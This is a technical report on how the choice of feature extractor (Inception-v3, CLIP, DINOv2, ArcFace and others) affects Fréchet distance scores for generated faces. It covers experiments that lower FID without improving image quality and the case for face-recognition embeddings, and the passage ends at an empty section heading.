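# Choosing the feature extractor for Fréchet distance when evaluating generated faces

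## How Fréchet distance scores a set of generated faces

A face generator is a neural network that produces photograph-like images of people who do not exist. Its developers need to know whether a new version is better than the last, but inspecting fifty thousand faces by eye is slow and hard to repeat, so they usually score the output automatically. They take a large set of generated faces and a large set of real photographs, called the reference set, and pass every image through a second network, the feature extractor, which was already trained for another purpose. The extractor turns each image into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The Fréchet distance (FD) measures how far apart the two sets of embeddings are, and a lower distance is better.

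In most published work the extractor is Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the object classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The score is then called Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception-v3 is a slightly odd choice for faces. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that ImageNet has classes for seat belts and bow ties but none for a person or a face. The score doesn't mathematically depend on Inception-v3, and swapping in another extractor is easy. But different extractors can rank the same generators differently, so anyone who reports a Fréchet distance for faces needs a reason for their choice of extractor.

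### Origins

In 1957 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet published a paper on how to measure the distance between two probability distributions. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the history from that paper to the modern score. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) brought the distance into image generation in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Their paper was mainly about a training rule for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. They needed a measure of progress, and the existing one, the Inception Score, used only the generated images.

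"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ...", which introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), first tested it on faces. The test damaged 50,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirling, scattered black and white pixels, and replacement of up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with each kind of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved in the wrong direction. This is a good argument for using FID over the Inception Score, but a weaker one for using it to judge modern generators. The damage was crude, and a score that responds to a black rectangle across a face may not distinguish between two generators whose faces both look real.

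### The calculation

The procedure has three steps. First, the extractor embeds every real and every generated image. With Inception-v3 the embedding consists of the 2,048 numbers in the network's last pooling layer, just before the layer that produces class scores. Second, the evaluator computes two summaries of each set: the mean embedding, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Third, the evaluator treats each set as if it were a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) with that mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. With r for real and g for generated:

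$$FD = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first part is the mean term, the squared straight-line distance between the two average embeddings. The second part, the covariance term, is zero when the two clouds have the same shape and grows as their shapes diverge. In this term, Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power of one half is a matrix square root, a matrix that gives Σ_rΣ_g when multiplied by itself.

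A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose an extractor gave only two numbers per face, and each set held four faces.

- Real faces: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2). The mean is (2, 1), the variances are 4 and 1, and the two numbers are uncorrelated.
- Faces from generator A: (2, 0), (4, 0), (2, 2), (4, 2). The mean is (3, 1) and the variances are 1 and 1.

The mean term is (2 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 1. For the covariance term, the product of the two matrices has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and its square root has 2 and 1, so the term is (4 + 1) + (1 + 1) − 2 × (2 + 1) = 1. Adding the two terms gives an FD of 2. Generator A's mean is slightly off, and its faces vary too little in the first number.

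Generator B produces faces at (1, 1), (5, 1), (1, 3) and (5, 3). Its variances equal those of the real faces, so the covariance term is zero. Its mean is (3, 2), so the mean term is 1 + 1 = 2, and its FD is also 2. FD therefore gives the same score to a generator that produces too narrow a range of faces and one that produces the full range in the wrong place.

The covariance term also registers combinations. Let both numbers have a variance of 1 in both sets, with equal means, but let them correlate at 0.8 among real faces and not at all among generated ones. If the two numbers happened to track age and eyeglasses, this would be a generator that gets each of them right on its own and then puts the glasses on people at random. The FD is about 0.42. (The product inside the square root has to be a matrix product. Sarıtaş and Ekenel (2024), in *Analyzing the Feature Extractor Networks for Face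 Image Synthesis*, print the formula with an element-by-element product, which would give 0 here.)

The two terms can work against each other. Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, built pairs of face sets that differed in how many faces had some attribute, such as wrinkled skin. As they made the sets more lopsided, the means moved apart, but each set also became more uniform, which shrank the covariance term and hid part of the difference. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, found differences in both mean and variance within a single score. They took the FID of 14.6 between images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and measured how much each direction in the embedding space contributed to it. The top direction contributed 24% of the score, mainly through a shift in the mean towards simpler pictures with a single subject.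 Along the second, the means coincided, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones.

Heusel and colleagues compare only the mean and covariance for practical reasons, and they chose the Gaussian because it adds the fewest assumptions once those two are fixed. Wu notes that two differently shaped distributions of features can therefore receive the same score if they share a mean and covariance.

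### The extractors

Two studies have compared feature extractors on faces. Kabra and Balakrishnan used six, and Sarıtaş and Ekenel used four. Together they cover the networks relevant to this report.

| Extractor | Training images | Training task | Numbers per embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, with class labels | Name the object class | 2,048 |
| SwAV | ImageNet, without labels | Assign different crops of one picture to the same cluster | 2,048 |
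| CLIP | Pictures with captions | Match each picture to its caption | 512 |
| DINOv2 | Very large picture collections, without labels | Learn general visual features from the pictures alone | 768 |
| FairFace | Faces labelled by race, age and gender | Predict those labels | 512 |
| ArcFace | Faces labelled by person | Place photographs of one person close together | 512 |

The training task matters because it determines which details a network can ignore. An object classifier can ignore the shape of an eyelid, for example, while a face-recognition network should give much the same embedding whether a person's hair is long or short. Kabra and Balakrishnan also included a copy of SwAV trained only on face photographs, which helps separate the effect of the training images from that of the training task. The separation is imperfect because the six networks also differ in architecture and embedding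 size.

Each of these names refers to a family of networks. For face recognition, Kabra and Balakrishnan used a 34-layer network trained on the Glint360k dataset, while Sarıtaş and Ekenel used a 100-layer network trained on the MS1MV3 dataset, so an "ArcFace FD" from one study is not the same measurement as one from the other.

### The reference photographs

The usual reference set is Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which has 70,000 face photographs at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Most face generators also train on it. CelebA-HQ, drawn from CelebA, has 30,000 images at the same resolution.

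An FD is always a distance to one reference set, so the score depends on which set is chosen. Sarıtaş and Ekenel scored CelebA-HQ against FFHQ as if a generator had produced it. With Inception-v3, the real celebrity photographs scored 72.4, while fakes from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN trained on FFHQ, scored 4.7. The other three extractors also put the real photographs much further from FFHQ than the fakes. FD therefore measures resemblance to the reference set, including its poses, crops, ages and lighting, and reflects realism only as far as realism contributes to that resemblance. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that, for images in general, how well FID follows sample quality depends on the reference set, even when DINOv2 replaces Inception-v3.

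### Measures that appear beside FD

The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), doesn't assume that the embeddings are Gaussian. It averages the similarity of embeddings within the real set and within the generated set, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) applies this calculation to Inception-v3 embeddings and defines the similarity of embeddings x and y as (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of dimensions in each embedding.

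Precision and recall give two scores instead of one. Each real embedding is the centre of a ball that extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated embeddings.

Human error rate doesn't use a feature extractor. It is the share of images that people misjudge when asked whether each one is real or generated. If half the images are real, an error rate of 50% means that the viewers are guessing, which is the best result a generator can be expected to achieve.

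These measures capture different things, as shown by truncation, a common sampling trick that restricts a generator to its more typical faces. When Kabra and Balakrishnan applied it to StyleGAN2, precision on Inception-v3 embeddings rose from 67.4% to 83.3% and recall fell from 50.2% to 26.5%. FID worsened from 3.1 to 21.0, so on that score the loss of variety far outweighed the gain in typical quality. Truncation might well have improved the generator's score on human error rate, since someone judging one face at a time cannot see that the generator has stopped producing unusual ones.

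### Comparing values from different extractors

Sarıtaş and Ekenel scored the same 50,000 StyleGAN2 faces with each of their four extractors. The FD was 4.7 with Inception-v3, 2.2 with CLIP, 53.3 with DINOv2 and 0.8 with ArcFace. Each network has its own arbitrary scale, so these scores don't show that the faces are nearly perfect as identities or poor by DINOv2's measure. Multiplying all the embeddings in the toy example by ten raises the FD from 2 to 200, though the faces are the same. Embeddings from different networks also contain different numbers of values, and FD adds up contributions from all of them.

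FD values can differ greatly in scale between extractors. *AdvFD* (2026) lists the FD between real, held-out ImageNet photographs and the ImageNet training set for six extractors. The values range from 0.04 with MAE to 56.87 with ConvNeXt, a factor of about 1,400 for the same photographs.

Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking of generators, so it makes sense to check whether CLIP and Inception-v3 rank two generators in the same order. Ratios within a single extractor are also unaffected, since a fall from 4 to 2 is a halving on any scale, but a halving under one extractor may not represent as much visible improvement as a halving under another. Scaling embeddings by different amounts, however, can change the ranking. Sarıtaş and Ekenel divided each embedding by its own length, a standard step in face recognition, and this alone reversed the ranking of two generators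 under Inception-v3. Projected FastGAN led StyleGAN2 by 4.52 to 4.72 before the division, and StyleGAN2 led by 0.0111 to 0.0115 after it.

To compare values across extractors, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, divide a generator's FD by the FD of held-out real images under the same extractor. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as the held-out images are. One ImageNet generator scored 1.98 with Inception-v3, 10.13 with DINOv2 and 31.03 with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as "perceptually twice as far", which seems too strong. FD is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 is a factor of about 1.4 in distance, and human perception may not match either number.

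In their blurring experiments on faces, Kabra and Balakrishnan divided each FD by the FD between the original photographs and completely blurred copies. A score of 1 therefore means the images are as far from the originals as completely blurred copies are, whereas on the other group's scale it means they are as good as real. Kabra and Balakrishnan did not normalize the FD when they scored generators. They had used all 70,000 FFHQ photographs as the reference set, which left no unused real faces from which to compute a divisor.

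### Weights and resizing

FID on FFHQ also depends on which Inception-v3 weights are used. The software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch supply networks with the same design but different learned weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored one StyleGAN2 generator with both. The generator scored 5.30 with TensorFlow's weights and 3.69 with PyTorch's, a drop of 30%. Repeating the evaluation with new random samples moved either score by only about 0.05, so chance does not explain the gap. The gap is also eight times the 0.20 difference between StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN above. The researchers recommend using the original TensorFlow weights whenever results need to be comparable.

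Resizing is a less obvious source of error. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so a 1024-pixel face has to be shrunk first. The resize functions in common libraries skip some of the smoothing that shrinking requires and leave jagged artefacts, which affect the extracted features. JPEG compression also affects the score, and Wu notes that in extreme cases such processing can lower the FID of images that it has made worse. Changing the extractor does not remove the problem, since each network has its own input size and needs its own resizing step.

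The number of images also matters, because small sets push the estimate upwards, and evaluators usually generate 50,000 images for that reason.

For StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, Kabra and Balakrishnan report an FID of 3.1, Sarıtaş and Ekenel 4.7, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues 5.30. The studies did not all use the same trained copy of the generator, image resolution or number of reference photographs, and any of these differences could explain part of the spread. With face-recognition embeddings, the first two studies differ even more, reporting 17.8 and 0.8. An FD copied from one paper into another paper's table is almost useless for comparison unless the whole pipeline matches. Comparisons are much more reliable when one team has scored all the generators with the same code.

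### FID in 2026

FID is still the default, though some papers now also report other distances. Lee and Kim (October 2026) call the Fréchet distance a de facto standard, and *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) treats FID as the standard metric. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) adds a DINOv2 distance as a check, and takes its Inception network from one source for ImageNet and from another for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. *RAP* (2026), which is about generating academic posters, reports FID and a DINOv2 distance side by side. *FeaTok* (2026) moves FID to an appendix and puts the six-extractor average of Yang and colleagues in the main text.

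The motivation for this comes mostly from ImageNet, where several recent generators have a lower FID than held-out real photographs, which score 1.68. Taken literally, this means the generated images are closer to the training set than real photographs are. Yang and colleagues trained a generator to an FID of 0.77, but people asked to choose between its images and real ones still preferred the real ones more often. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, so its lack of a face class cannot explain this discrepancy.

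## Experiments that lower the Inception score without improving the faces

A direct way to test a score is to lower it on purpose and check whether the images improve. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for FID on faces. They lowered the FID of a StyleGAN2 generator, trained on FFHQ at 256 × 256 pixels, from 5.30 to 1.78 by changing only which of its faces they evaluated, without retraining it or editing any images. They had first mapped which parts of a face image affect FID, and the maps partly explain why this selection lowers it.

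### Which parts of a picture move the score

FID describes a set of images, so a single picture has no FID of its own. The researchers got around this by computing the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated faces in advance and then adding one more. With N = 50,000 and f for the new face's embedding, the updated mean is

$$\mu_g' = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g + \frac{1}{N}\,f$$

and the covariance gets a similar small update. They then traced the resulting FID back to regions of the new picture with Grad-CAM, a standard method for locating the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision.

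The researchers started the tracing at the last layer of Inception-v3 that retains spatial information. That layer has 2,048 feature maps, each an 8 × 8 grid, and averaging each grid gives one of the 2,048 numbers in the embedding. They weighted each map by the average squared gradient of FID with respect to its 64 values. They then added up the weighted maps to get an 8 × 8 sensitivity map, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph.

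On FFHQ, the sensitive regions typically lie outside the face, on ties, seat belts and hats. They closely match the regions associated with the image's top ImageNet class, even though the calculation doesn't use the class prediction. Because ImageNet has no class for people, Inception-v3 gives its highest score for a portrait to something like "bow tie", "seat belt", "mortarboard" or "oboe". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting classes fringe classes, and the features behind them fringe features. Sensitivity averaged over 50,000 generated faces was also greatest outside the face. On LSUN Cat, the sensitive regions lay much more on the animal, because ImageNet has several cat classes, though some background objects, such as a washbasin, still showed up.

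To check the maps, the researchers split each image's pixels into a more sensitive and a less sensitive half and added noise to one half at a time. Noise in the more sensitive half raised FID more.

The maps depend on the generator as well as the extractor. The gradient of the mean term with respect to the new embedding is 2(μ_g′ − μ_r)/N, which is zero for any feature whose average is already the same in real and generated faces. The gradient of the covariance term is also zero once the covariances match. Low sensitivity on a face could therefore mean that Inception-v3 has few useful features there, or that StyleGAN2 already reproduces those features accurately. Grad-CAM maps of the class predictions, which don't involve FID, highlight similar regions, and this favours the first explanation.

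Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, repeated the exercise with other extractors. On FFHQ, Inception-v3 again gave regions that were mostly off the face. CLIP gave the lips, eyes and other main features, and DINOv2 gave the structure of the whole image, with some emphasis on the important objects. SwAV overlapped more with the ImageNet classifiers than the other self-supervised networks did. This is a reason to expect a CLIP or DINOv2 distance to respond to the face itself, but only a mild one, since it rests on reading heatmaps by eye. The colours can also mislead. In these maps the sign comes from the network's activations, so deep blue can mark a region that matters as much as bright yellow does. (Inception-v3's activations at the relevant layer are never negative, so the original maps escape this problem.)

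### Why the features behave like class labels

Inception-v3 computes its class scores z from the 2,048 features f in one affine step, z = Wf + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. Training used the features mainly to compute these scores, so it did little to preserve information that doesn't help separate ImageNet classes. If the features have mean μ and covariance Σ, the class scores have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Two sets of faces with matching feature means and covariances therefore have matching class-score means and covariances, and a generator that produces too few bow ties will usually have a higher FID as a result.

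There are only 1,008 class scores, so the features can vary along at least 1,040 independent directions without changing any of them, and FID measures differences along those directions too. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on both the features and the class scores for a series of StyleGAN2 training snapshots, and the two distances correlated almost perfectly. On its own this is weak evidence of a close link between them, since nearly any sensible metric improves as a generator trains, and the researchers call it only a guiding experiment.

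Lee and Kim used the affine step to label the directions in the feature space that contribute most to FID. Each class has its own row in W, and each row is a direction in that space, so the class names can serve as labels. When they compared Stable Diffusion images with COCO photographs, one direction accounted for 2.5% of the score and matched none of their photographic concepts, such as brightness or crowd density. A combination of the rows for Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito matched it better, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 against 0.17 (1 would be a perfect match), but much of that direction remains undescribed by the class labels.

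### Matching the class counts

If the features behave like class labels, then giving the generated set the same mix of labels as the real set should lower FID. The simplest test matches only the Top-1 class, which is the highest-scoring class for each picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted the Top-1 classes of 50,000 real FFHQ photographs, then drew generated faces until each class had as many generated faces as real ones. If 2,000 of the real photographs had "bow tie" as their Top-1 class, they would keep only the first 2,000 generated bow-tie faces. This lowered FID by 11.3%, from 5.30 to 4.70.

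A drop of that size might be too small for anyone to see in the pictures, so they built a stronger version that tries to match all the fringe features at once. It works as follows:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate faces and compute their Inception-v3 embeddings f_i.
2. Give each face a weight w_i, equal for all faces at the start.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the candidates, counting each face in proportion to its weight.
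4. Compute FID between these weighted statistics and those of 50,000 real photographs, adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower it, and return to step 3.
5. Treat the final weights as probabilities and draw 50,000 faces, with repeats allowed.

In symbols, the procedure looks for the weights that minimise FD when the generated mean and covariance are

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \Sigma_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

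The algorithm stores the logarithm of each weight, which keeps the weights positive. It ran for about 100,000 rounds, which took roughly 48 hours on one graphics processor. Most of that time went to computing the matrix square root.

The researchers then scored the selected faces with three extractors they had not used to select them. One was ResNet-50, another network trained to classify ImageNet images.

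| Extractor | ImageNet in its training | Random faces | Top-1 classes matched | Fully reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Images and labels | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | Images and labels | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | Images only | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | None | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The Fréchet distance falls less when the extractor's connection with ImageNet labels is weaker. Choosing the weights using only the class scores, instead of the features, still lowered FID by 58.1%, to 2.22. This is much better evidence that the class scores contain most of what FID measures here than the correlation across snapshots is.

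The researchers also lowered FID without using the class scores. They reduced each face to a list of its N highest-scoring classes and chose weights so that the lists, including which classes occurred together, matched between real and generated faces. FID dropped quickly as N grew and levelled off slightly above 1.78. Matching lists of classes from the middle of each face's ranking lowered FID much less. The CLIP distance stayed almost flat throughout.

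Replacing the Fréchet formula doesn't help, because the problem comes from the embeddings. KID, which uses the same embeddings as FID, fell by 87.5% on the reweighted faces, although the procedure never optimised it. A version of KID with a different similarity function, sensitive to every difference between two distributions of embeddings, fell by 88.1%.

The researchers compared the tenth of the candidates with the smallest weights and the tenth with the largest. Both groups contained realistic faces and faces with obvious defects, in roughly equal proportions, so the method had not lowered FID by removing the defective ones. Random samples from before and after the reweighting also looked much alike.

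A fair objection is that FD compares populations, and a generator that puts too few people in bow ties does have a flaw, even if nobody would spot it in a grid of sample faces. Correcting the proportions is a real improvement, but it is trivial for most purposes and hardly seems to justify a two-thirds cut in the score, which would count as a breakthrough in a paper about a new generator.

The missing face class explains why the sensitive regions fall on accessories, but FID is nearly as easy to lower when ImageNet's classes fit the subject. The same reweighting cut FID by 63.0% on LSUN Cat, where ImageNet does have suitable classes, and by 62.7% on a set of cars, which suggests that the missing class isn't the only cause.

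### Whether the CLIP distance would have registered an improvement

The claim that the faces did not improve depends heavily on the CLIP row of the table, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues confirmed their visual impression with other extractors rather than a panel of human raters. A sceptic could argue that the faces did get better and CLIP embeddings are less sensitive, in which case a fall of a few per cent might be significant.

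The researchers anticipate this in a footnote, replying that the CLIP distance can fall a long way when quality visibly improves and citing a difference of about 40% between Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2. The comparison supports their reply, but it doesn't show how far the distance would move for a slight improvement, because the gap in quality between those two generators is large. Making a known, modest improvement to one generator's faces and recording both distances would be a better calibration.

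The experiment is also lopsided because it chose weights to minimise only the Inception-v3 distance, and any score should fall furthest when it is the one being minimised. Reweighting the same faces to minimise the CLIP distance would presumably have lowered that distance a lot and FID less, and by the same reasoning CLIP would have looked like the faulty extractor. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues leave such tests of other extractors to future work.

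The ResNet-50 row is what rescues the argument, I think it is fair to say, from being a demonstration about optimisation in general.

The weights weren't optimized to lower the ResNet-50 distance either, yet it fell by 37.0%, almost nine times as much as the CLIP distance. If the weights had merely exploited quirks of Inception-v3, the ResNet-50 distance should have changed about as little as CLIP's. ResNet-50, like Inception-v3, was trained on ImageNet labels, so most of the fall in FID came from class content that CLIP embeddings barely capture. The researchers concede that the faces may also have improved very slightly.

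### Where FID remains dependable

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. They think a large value is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and that FID is highly dependable for following a single training run as it converges. They also think that FID gains from tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) generally come with better-looking results. At least part of this rests on personal communication with people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models, rather than on measurements.

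FID becomes less reliable when comparing different architectures or training methods, because one of them may reproduce fringe features better for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers are most wary of generators that use an ImageNet-trained network during training, as Projected FastGAN does. They advise checking any improvement in FID with an extractor that was not trained on ImageNet, and suggest CLIP, SwAV or a network with random weights. However, SwAV did learn from ImageNet pictures, and its 12.7% fall suggests that it is a less independent check than CLIP.

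Lee and Kim's results weaken the claim about hyperparameters. When they increased the number of sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, ImageReward, a learned predictor of human preference, improved while FID on COCO got worse. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in feature space, associated with simple, single-subject pictures. A similar direction dominated the DINOv2 distance, so changing the extractor would not obviously have solved the problem. However, COCO is full of cluttered scenes, whereas FFHQ consists of centred portraits, so this mechanism may not apply to faces.

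### Generators trained on the Fréchet distance

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues worried mostly about generators that lower FID by accident. In 2026, several groups began training generators to lower the Fréchet distance directly. Their experiments test the same weakness much more strongly than reweighting does, though the main ones use ImageNet and none of the results below concern faces.

The obstacle had been sample size, since one training step handles perhaps a thousand images, far too few for a usable estimate of FD. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on the FD of each batch of 1,024 images alone, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. Their method, FD-loss, estimates the statistics from many recent batches but adjusts the generator only through the images in the current one. One version keeps a queue of recent embeddings, and with 50,000 in the queue FID fell to 0.89. The other keeps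 running averages:

$$\mu \leftarrow 0.999\,\mu + 0.001\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

with the same rule for the second moments, from which it recovers the covariance. This version reached 0.81. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies the idea to the decoder, the part of some generators that turns a compressed code into pixels.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same generator on other extractors, which is close to the missing reverse experiment. The DINOv2 and CLIP columns below are ratios to held-out real photographs. No generator in the table was trained on CLIP.

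| Extractor used in training | FID | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 3.31 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.11 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.27 | 10.84 |

Each distance fell furthest when the generator was trained on it, as a sceptic would expect, but the gains carried over to other distances unequally. Training on Inception-v3 lowered the CLIP ratio by about 10%, while training on DINOv2 lowered it by 32% but made FID worse. Training on SigLIP lowered the CLIP ratio by 53%, though this overstates SigLIP's advantage because it is closely related to CLIP. Yang and colleagues found that all the trained generators produced better pictures than the starting point, but the one with the lowest FID did not produce the best. Those trained on the newer extractors produced objects with better structure.

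Reweighting can lower FID while leaving image quality much the same, but optimisation can lower it while making the images visibly worse. Yang and colleagues trained one generator on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. Its FID fell from 3.31 to 2.09, but its images had clear artefacts and unnatural colours. In *AdvFD*, the researchers left a generator untouched and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was plainly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

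*AdvFD* also reports a training run in which the Inception-v3 ratio fell by 29.4% between 50,000 and 75,000 steps while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues considered FID highly dependable for uses such as following a single run, but this evidently doesn't apply when the run's objective is the Inception-v3 distance.

*AdvFD* addresses this by adding an extractor that keeps learning during training. The extractor learns to increase the distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. Because the extractor could increase the distance just by scaling up its embeddings, the method rescales them by the spread of the real images' embeddings. FID climbed to 10.69 when this step was left out. With it, one generator's average ratio on three extractors not used in training fell from 5.46 to 3.20, while its FID hardly moved, from 0.77 to 0.73.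 Inception-v3 was the best starting point for the learning extractor, and the researchers conclude that the weakness comes from keeping an extractor fixed, whichever one it is. That may be right for training, but it helps little with evaluation, where scores are comparable only if the extractor stays the same.

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored two ImageNet generators, pMF-H and JiT-H, after both had been trained on the Inception-v3 distance (FID). Measured on 100,000 images each, pMF-H's FID had fallen from 1.97 to 0.39 and its DINOv2 distance from 111.19 to 68.44. JiT-H, which had been ahead on both measures before this training, also reached an FID of 0.39, down from 1.65, but its DINOv2 distance rose from 79.93 to 124.22. Some of that rise probably comes from the retrained JiT-H running its network only once per image, while the original runs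 it 99 times. Anyone who trains a face generator this way will need to evaluate it with an extractor that wasn't used in the training.

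## Reasons for and against face-recognition embeddings

A face-recognition network such as ArcFace is an obvious candidate to replace Inception-v3, since it was trained on millions of faces rather than on ImageNet classes such as "bow tie". But a network that can tell people apart isn't necessarily good at telling real photographs from flawed imitations. Most of the theoretical arguments for and against using one follow from how these networks are trained.

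### The ArcFace loss

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, train their network as a classifier with one class per person. One of their training sets, MS1MV2, has 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. The network turns each photograph into a 512-number embedding, and a final layer holds one more 512-number vector for each person, which acts as that person's centre. The method scales every embedding and every centre to length 1. They all then lie on a sphere, and only the angles between them matter. For one photograph of person p, the loss can be written as

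$$\ell_p = \log\Bigl(1+\sum_{k\neq p}\exp\bigl(s\,[\cos\theta_k-\cos(\theta_p+m)]\bigr)\Bigr)$$

θ_p is the angle between the photograph's embedding and that person's centre, and θ_k is its angle to the centre of another person k. The scale s is 64, and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the photographs.

With m set to zero, this is an ordinary classification loss on a sphere. The margin adds 29° to the angle between each photograph and its own centre before the loss computes the score. A photograph 30° from its centre scores 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 without the margin and 33.3 with it. The right centre therefore scores highest only if it is closer than every other centre by more than 29°. During training, the typical angle between a photograph and its centre falls from about 90° to about 30°. Deng and colleagues then discard the centres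 and keep the part that computes embeddings, which also works on people who were not in the training set.

### What the training keeps and discards

The loss depends only on the angles between a photograph's embedding and the centres. For fixed centres, the best embedding for a photograph of a given person is therefore the same whatever the lighting, expression, background or image quality. Training pushes the network to remove what varies between photographs of one person and keep what distinguishes that person from everyone else, which is mostly facial structure.

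*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) describes an artificial training set that makes this division explicit. The set has 363 rendered images of each of 8,631 invented people, with face shape and texture fixed for each person while expression, pose and lighting vary. The division is less clear in real photographs. If someone has the same haircut in every picture, the haircut helps to identify them, and the loss doesn't penalize the network for encoding it.

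The consequence for FD is easiest to see by splitting the covariance matrix. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the standard formula for data that fall into classes. If the classes are people, and person p accounts for a share π_p of the photographs, with mean embedding μ_p and covariance C_p, then

$$\Sigma = \sum_p \pi_p C_p + \sum_p \pi_p(\mu_p-\mu)(\mu_p-\mu)^{\top}$$

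Face embeddings vary both among photographs of the same person and between people. ArcFace training shrinks the first kind of variation relative to the second. Fréchet distance on ArcFace embeddings therefore mainly compares two populations of people, and implausible lighting might increase it very little if the generator produces the right mix of faces.

### Arguments in favour

Liu and colleagues made an early case for face-specific features. They damaged 10,000 CelebA photographs by adding noise, covering seven of 64 squares with a colour taken from the face, or swapping squares of the face around. People rank the noisy faces best and the scrambled ones worst, but FID, where lower is better, reversed this order, with scores of 76 for noisy faces, 74 for covered ones and 71 for scrambled ones. An autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input) trained on CelebA gave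 the human order. A GAN's discriminator gave the wrong order, scoring the scrambled faces at 28,557 and the noisy ones at 122,466, so training on faces is evidently not enough. Neither the autoencoder nor the discriminator was a face-recognition network.

*An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) provides a more direct argument for recognition features. One generator, IVI-GAN, often produced faces that were meant to show different people but had recognition embeddings close enough to count as a match. Scores from LPIPS, a general measure of how different two pictures look, barely reflected the problem. Anyone who needs a large set of distinct people would want a score that detects these repeated identities.

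Invariance can also be useful. Sarıtaş and Ekenel compared real celebrity photographs and StyleGAN2's fakes with FFHQ. Every extractor's FD put the celebrities much further from FFHQ than the fakes, but ArcFace gave the celebrities slightly higher precision, with 77.5% of them falling near FFHQ photographs against 75.4% of the fakes. With Inception-v3, the figures were 19.4% and 68.4%. ArcFace was the only one of the four extractors to give the real photographs higher precision, perhaps because it disregards some of the differences in cropping and lighting between the celebrity photographs and FFHQ.

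ArcFace embeddings also have only 512 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, compared with about 2.1 million for Inception-v3's 2,048 dimensions. This difference matters when images are scarce. FaceNet, an older recogniser, produces only 128 dimensions in the version that *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) describes. ArcFace also learned no ImageNet classes, so it meets the condition that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues set for an independent check on FID. CLIP shares both advantages, so ArcFace's distinctive feature is its specialisation in faces.

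It is not entirely clear how closely ArcFace's features follow the visible face. Sarıtaş and Ekenel averaged Grad-CAM maps over StyleGAN2's faces and found that ArcFace's most sensitive area was at the very top of the face, while CLIP's was in the upper centre. They suggest that ArcFace may store information about the upper face in those positions. If so, the map shows where the network holds the information rather than which part of the picture it came from.

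### Flaws that recognition may ignore

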